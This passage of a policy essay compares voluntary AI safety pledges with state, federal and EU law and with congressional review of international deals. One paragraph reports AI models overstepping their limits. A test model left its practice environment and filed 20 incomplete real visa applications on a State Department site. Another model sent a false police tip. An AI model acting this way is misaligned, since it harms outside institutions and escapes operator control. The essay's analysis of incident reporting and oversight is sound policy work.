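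The effect of outside checking is the hardest to judge, because it also determines what researchers can see. Promises that anyone can check will look better kept than those outsiders can't check, even if companies keep both equally well. The low scores on securing model weights could reflect poor security, companies not disclosing their security measures, or some of each. METR's team might be able to tell which is true at Anthropic, but not at the other 15 companies.

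This answer is tentative because it rests on only six cases, two of them from Anthropic. The features also tend to appear together, since promises that demand little of a company are often precise and easy to check, and six cases are too few to separate their effects. Company size may also explain part of the pattern. In the White House scores, the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, averaged 74 per cent and the other ten companies about 41 per cent, but the members include some of the world's richest companies, which can afford more staff to work on safety and to write about that work.

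Anthropic and OpenAI made much the same promise about evaluators in the same month, at similar cost and under the same law, so their pledges are easier to compare than most. If by next autumn OpenAI has given METR or another group access similar to what Anthropic has given, companies may find it harder to abandon a public promise that a rival has already kept than one would expect from the White House scores.

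## How legislatures can give a promise legal force afterwards

A legislature that had no part in a company's promise could still turn it into a legal duty, for example by requiring the access that Anthropic has given METR. It could also penalise companies for breaking safety policies they wrote themselves, attach legal advantages to a voluntary code, or make the executive disclose its deals with other governments. These methods differ in how much legislators can see and in whether legislators can delay or stop anything.

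### Writing the Accord into law

The Accord suggests codification through "laws or regulations", as quoted by The Western Journal, but only "over time", as Crowell & Moring point out. An agency could issue regulations without a new vote in Congress if an existing statute gave it the power, but no federal statute clearly empowers an agency to order safety audits of frontier models.

On 29 September, the day of the signing, opponents in Congress blocked a bill that would have made safety reviews mandatory. Similar bills were already in circulation. In July, Senator Mark Warner of Virginia proposed compulsory government testing before deployment and voluntary incident reports (Curi 2026, *Inside Sen. Mark Warner's AI plan*). The bill closest to the Accord is the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House that month with four colleagues.

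The FRONTIER Act shows how much codification could change even if Congress kept the Accord's basic structure. Under the Accord, a company picks its own auditor. It does not have to publish the results, according to PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House's Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached*. Under the bill, a new under secretary of commerce would license the organisations that assess developers. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that the commerce secretary could also suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". A company that refused to comply could face civil or criminal penalties.

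Federal codification could also remove protections. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the bill would set uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules. If the final text barred states from requiring more, developers might have lighter duties in some states than they do now.

Companies have their own reason to want a statute. Competitors who set standards together, as the Accord's signatories plan to do, risk breaking antitrust law. Crowell & Moring report that plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to "pace" AI development. Congress could remove much of that risk by granting an exemption or having an agency set the standards, neither of which Trump can do by signing an accord.

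These bills were unlikely to pass in 2026. House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that Congress could not rush AI legislation, and the House was about to leave Washington until after the midterm elections. In *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, Gold (2026) cited sources who thought only one bill had a chance before 2027. Senators Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz backed it, as did the majority leader, John Thune, who largely controls what the Senate votes on, but a week later they had still not introduced it. Bills that have not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will have to start again.

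### The Super Intelligence Force

Meanwhile, the executive has been working out how to implement the Accord. On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a group of officials chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its other leaders are Andrew Ferguson of the FTC, Emil Michael of the Defense Department and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. Stan (2026) points out in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* that the Force has no statutory authority. Its members can use the powers of their own agencies, but the Force cannot create new duties for companies.

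The Force adopted its charter at its first formal meeting on 15 October. Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that this started a 120-day period, ending on 12 February 2027, for settling how the government should handle AI. The members commissioned a report on AI risk from the president's science advisers and, by the White House's account, did not discuss any new laws or rules. Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, took charge of a working group on the Accord, and Michael began designing a system for companies to report incidents.

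Two days later, Clayton sounded more like a regulator. MeriTalk (2026) quotes him telling an interviewer that Americans "want to know the government is the cop on the beat" and that a company is responsible if its product hacks a website. It also reports that he stressed the need to act on the Accord's commitments and that the Force was considering mandatory incident reporting.

The Force had already told developers that they must disclose incidents immediately, but no statute made this a legal duty. The guidance that three federal agencies published the day after the October meeting is also voluntary. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) explains that the guidance covers "control incidents", in which an AI agent takes significant actions nobody asked for and compromises the limits its operator set. These count even if nobody outside the company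 is affected. The guidance also provides channels for reporting near-misses.

Two incidents at Anthropic show problems that a mandatory reporting rule would have to address. A model in testing was meant to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications between May and August 2026. Another model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic noticed in late September and told the police in early October. Most of that delay came before the company knew, so a duty to report immediately would have saved only a few days, while a rule requiring good monitoring might have saved two months.

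Hoefer also describes a conflict between candour and liability. A useful report explains what failed and what engineers knew at the time, which a plaintiff or prosecutor would also want to know. The Force cannot promise a company that courts won't admit its report as evidence, but Congress can. It did so in a 2022 law that requires reports of cyber incidents at critical infrastructure but keeps those reports out of court.

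#### Dates for the Accord's promises

On 3 December the Force met representatives of the six signatories and agreed on dates, which the Accord lacked. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the White House said each company would form its internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. The companies are also to announce by that date a process for controls that stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. They committed to minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, and "will aim to" have a board committee meet by then to review compliance.

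This is an improvement, because companies have been better at keeping precise promises. From January, a journalist can ask a signatory to name its auditor, and a company without one will clearly have missed the deadline. But the company still chooses the auditor and writes the standards. The promise about the board committee is weaker than the one about the auditor, perhaps because the people at the meeting could not speak for their boards.

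Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, reports that Clayton may let leading companies set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards. American stockbrokers have had such an organisation since the 1930s, but it depends on a 1938 statute, and federal regulators must approve most of its rules. It can discipline brokers effectively because the law requires most of them to belong. Without such a law, an AI body could expel a developer, but the developer could keep training models.

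The administration's proposals to Congress will probably favour light rules. Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) describes a Justice Department group that acts as the department's main contact with the Force and advises on bills that promote innovation "without burdensome regulation". The group has also taken over the work of the unit that Trump created to challenge state AI laws.

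### State laws on companies' own safety frameworks

California passed its own law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which has been in force since 1 January 2026. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, but its main duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, protect model weights and respond to incidents. The Act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

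At Seoul, companies promised to publish much the same kind of framework that California's SB 53 now requires. SB 53 also requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. This fills a gap in the law of deception, because the attorney general has to show only that a company did not follow its framework, not that it misled any customer. A separate provision prohibits materially false or misleading statements about compliance, except those a company made reasonably and in good faith.

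The law does much less to stop a company from weakening its framework. A developer that makes a material change has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons. Anthropic would have met that requirement when it dropped its general pledge to pause, because it published a long explanation. In any case, the company had published a separate compliance framework for California in December 2025 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. A company can therefore keep its strongest promises out of the text that the state enforces.

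SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days of discovering them, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. But it defines these incidents narrowly, covering, for example, a loss of control that causes death or injury, and a model that deceives its developer in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Twenty incomplete visa applications would probably not qualify. They fit the federal guidance's more useful definition of a control incident well, but that guidance creates no legal duty to report them.

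The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have gone further than California's law by prohibiting the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after legislators agreed to amendments that removed the prohibition and brought the text close to California's. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and sets penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

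Illinois's SB 315 adds safety audits, which give officials another source of information. In California, officials depend largely on what companies report and what employees are willing to disclose. Crowell & Moring note that California has since passed its own laws for validating AI auditors, which could help answer a question the Accord left open about who is qualified to do the work.

The penalties are small for companies of this size. For a developer that barely counts as large under California's law, $1 million is 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue, and for the leading developers it is a far smaller share. Fines for repeated violations would add up, and a public finding that a company had ignored its own safety policy might harm it more than the fine.

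### The EU's code of practice

The European Union attached a voluntary code to a statute from the start. The European Parliament approved the AI Act in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46. The Act requires providers of general-purpose models to document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Providers of models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training takes more than 10^25 operations, must also evaluate and secure the models, reduce their risks and report serious incidents. These duties began to apply to new models in August 2025, whether or not a company had signed the code.

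The code of practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025, sets out in detail how to meet these duties. A signatory promises, for example, to report within two days an incident that seriously disrupts critical infrastructure. A company that follows the code can use it to show that it complies, while one that stays out has to satisfy the Commission in some other way. The Commission must also take a company's commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine.

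Meta refused to sign the European code, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, but the Act binds both companies. This is the main difference from the Accord, which imposes nothing on the companies that declined it. A developer can leave the code without penalty, but it gains little by leaving, because the duties remain and it must find another way to prove that it meets them.

The Commission has had the power to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and require a provider to reduce a risk or withdraw the model from the European market. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, several hundred times the maximum fine for a single violation in California.

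The European approach only partly answers the argument from consent. Elected legislators voted on the duties but not on the code, which contains most of the detail. The Act also lets the Commission give a code general validity across the EU without another vote in Parliament. But legislators set the code's purpose and can amend the Act if they dislike the result, so they have had more say over the code than Congress has had over the Accord.

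### Reporting and reviewing deals with other governments

Congress has less control over what presidents promise abroad. It passed the Case Act in 1972, after senators discovered that successive administrations had made secret military agreements with countries including Laos and Thailand. The Act required the executive to send Congress the text of every binding agreement that was not a treaty. The 2022 reform extended this requirement to significant non-binding instruments, and it also requires agencies to send their agreements to the State Department within 15 days of signing.

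Trump and Xi reached an understanding in Washington on 25 September 2026. If it qualifies, the State Department had to report it to Congress by the end of October and must normally publish it by 23 January 2027. The Shenzhen understanding is harder to classify. Congress has long required officials to write down binding oral agreements, but it is less clear what they must do about nonbinding oral promises.

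Reporting lets legislators see a deal, but not delay or stop it. Congress went further with the Iran Nuclear Agreement Review Act of 2015, which passed 98 to 1 in the Senate and 400 to 25 in the House while negotiations were still going on. Its definition of "agreement" covered a deal whether or not it was legally binding. Barack Obama had to submit the text and all related documents within five days of reaching a deal. Congress then had 30 days to review them, or 60 if they arrived during the summer, and during the review the president could not lift any sanctions that Congress had imposed.

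Stopping the deal was much harder than delaying it. The Supreme Court had ruled in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that Congress cannot cancel executive action by a resolution that never goes to the president, so a resolution of disapproval had to survive a veto. Under the review act, 34 senators, enough to defeat a treaty, could have saved the deal by upholding a veto. Obama did not need his veto, because on 10 September 2015 the resolution's supporters won only 58 of the 60 votes they needed to end debate in the Senate.

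The review act gave Congress no comparable power over withdrawal from the deal. It required the president to certify every 90 days that Iran was complying. When Trump declined to certify this in October 2017, Congress had 60 days to restore sanctions through a fast-track procedure and did not use it. He withdrew in May 2018 without needing a vote.

Congress could write a similar law for agreements with China on AI, but the delay mattered in 2015 because Obama could not carry out his side of the deal without waiving sanctions that Congress had passed. A delay would matter for an AI agreement only if the agreement depended on a comparable power, such as relaxing export controls on chips. The president can carry out the Shenzhen understanding by military order, so legislators would do better to enact that rule themselves. In December 2024, a month after Biden and Xi agreed to keep humans in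 control of nuclear weapons, Congress put a similar principle into its annual defence act as a statement of policy. Such a statement is easier to ignore than a prohibition, though it is also easier to pass.

### The case against codifying early

Statutes on technology can become outdated. A US privacy law of 1986 let officials obtain emails more than 180 days old without a warrant, because storage was expensive and legislators assumed that people had abandoned any message they left on a server that long. By 2010, millions of people kept years of email online, but Congress had still not changed the rule. That year, a federal appeals court held that the Constitution required a warrant.

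AI law could become outdated faster. California and New York identify frontier models partly by the computing power used to train them, so their laws would not cover a developer that learned to build an equally dangerous model with less. Tests also become obsolete, as Anthropic's quick tests of biological knowledge did. If Congress had written those tests into law in 2023, companies might still be running them.

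Fathom (2026), a non-profit that campaigns for independent verification of AI, argues that "trying to write the perfect rules and freezing them in place won't work". It supports the FRONTIER Act because the bill would license competing verifiers, let them improve their methods, and allow the government to revoke a verifier's licence if its work proved unreliable. It also wants the government to be able to act earlier, before a catastrophe is imminent.

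Early laws can also favour the people who helped to shape them, including auditors as well as large developers. A law that requires audits guarantees customers for auditors, and those who have promoted a particular model of verification may be well placed to supply it. The problem is worse if a legislature tries to keep its law flexible by enforcing whatever rules companies write for themselves. SB 53 takes this approach, so it will probably become outdated slowly, but it leaves the most important choices to the developers.

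Legislators can address some of this when they draft a law. California's law requires a state department to recommend updates to the law's definitions every year. Canada's Bank Act expires unless Parliament renews it, normally every five years, which forces a review even if nobody is campaigning for one. Waiting is also risky, because a promise without a statute can disappear before the legislature decides what to do about it.

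The objection is therefore strong against a law that specifies tests or risk thresholds. It is much weaker against duties to report incidents, describe safety practices truthfully and give an outside auditor access, because these duties do not depend on how a model works. Airlines and banks have operated under similar rules through decades of technical change.

### Approval, exit and penalties compared

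| Instrument | Who approves it | Who can end it | What a breach costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Accord | Trump and six company chiefs | Any signatory, for its own company | No penalty in the text; possibly a deception case |
| June 2026 executive order on frontier models | The president | Any president | No formal penalty for a developer that declines to take part |
| FRONTIER Act, if enacted | Congress and the president | A later Congress, by statute | Civil or criminal penalties; the government could suspend development |
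| California's SB 53 | State legislature and governor | A later state legislature; Congress could override it | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | State legislature and governor | A later state legislature; Congress could override it | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
| EU code of practice | The companies that sign it, under an Act that EU legislators passed | A company can leave, but only EU legislators can repeal the duties behind it | For breaking the Act, up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million |
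| Non-binding deal with another state, reported to Congress | The president | Either government | No legal penalty; the other side may stop cooperating |
| Non-binding deal under a review act like that of 2015 | The president, unless Congress enacts a disapproval | Either government | The same, plus any sanctions that Congress restores |
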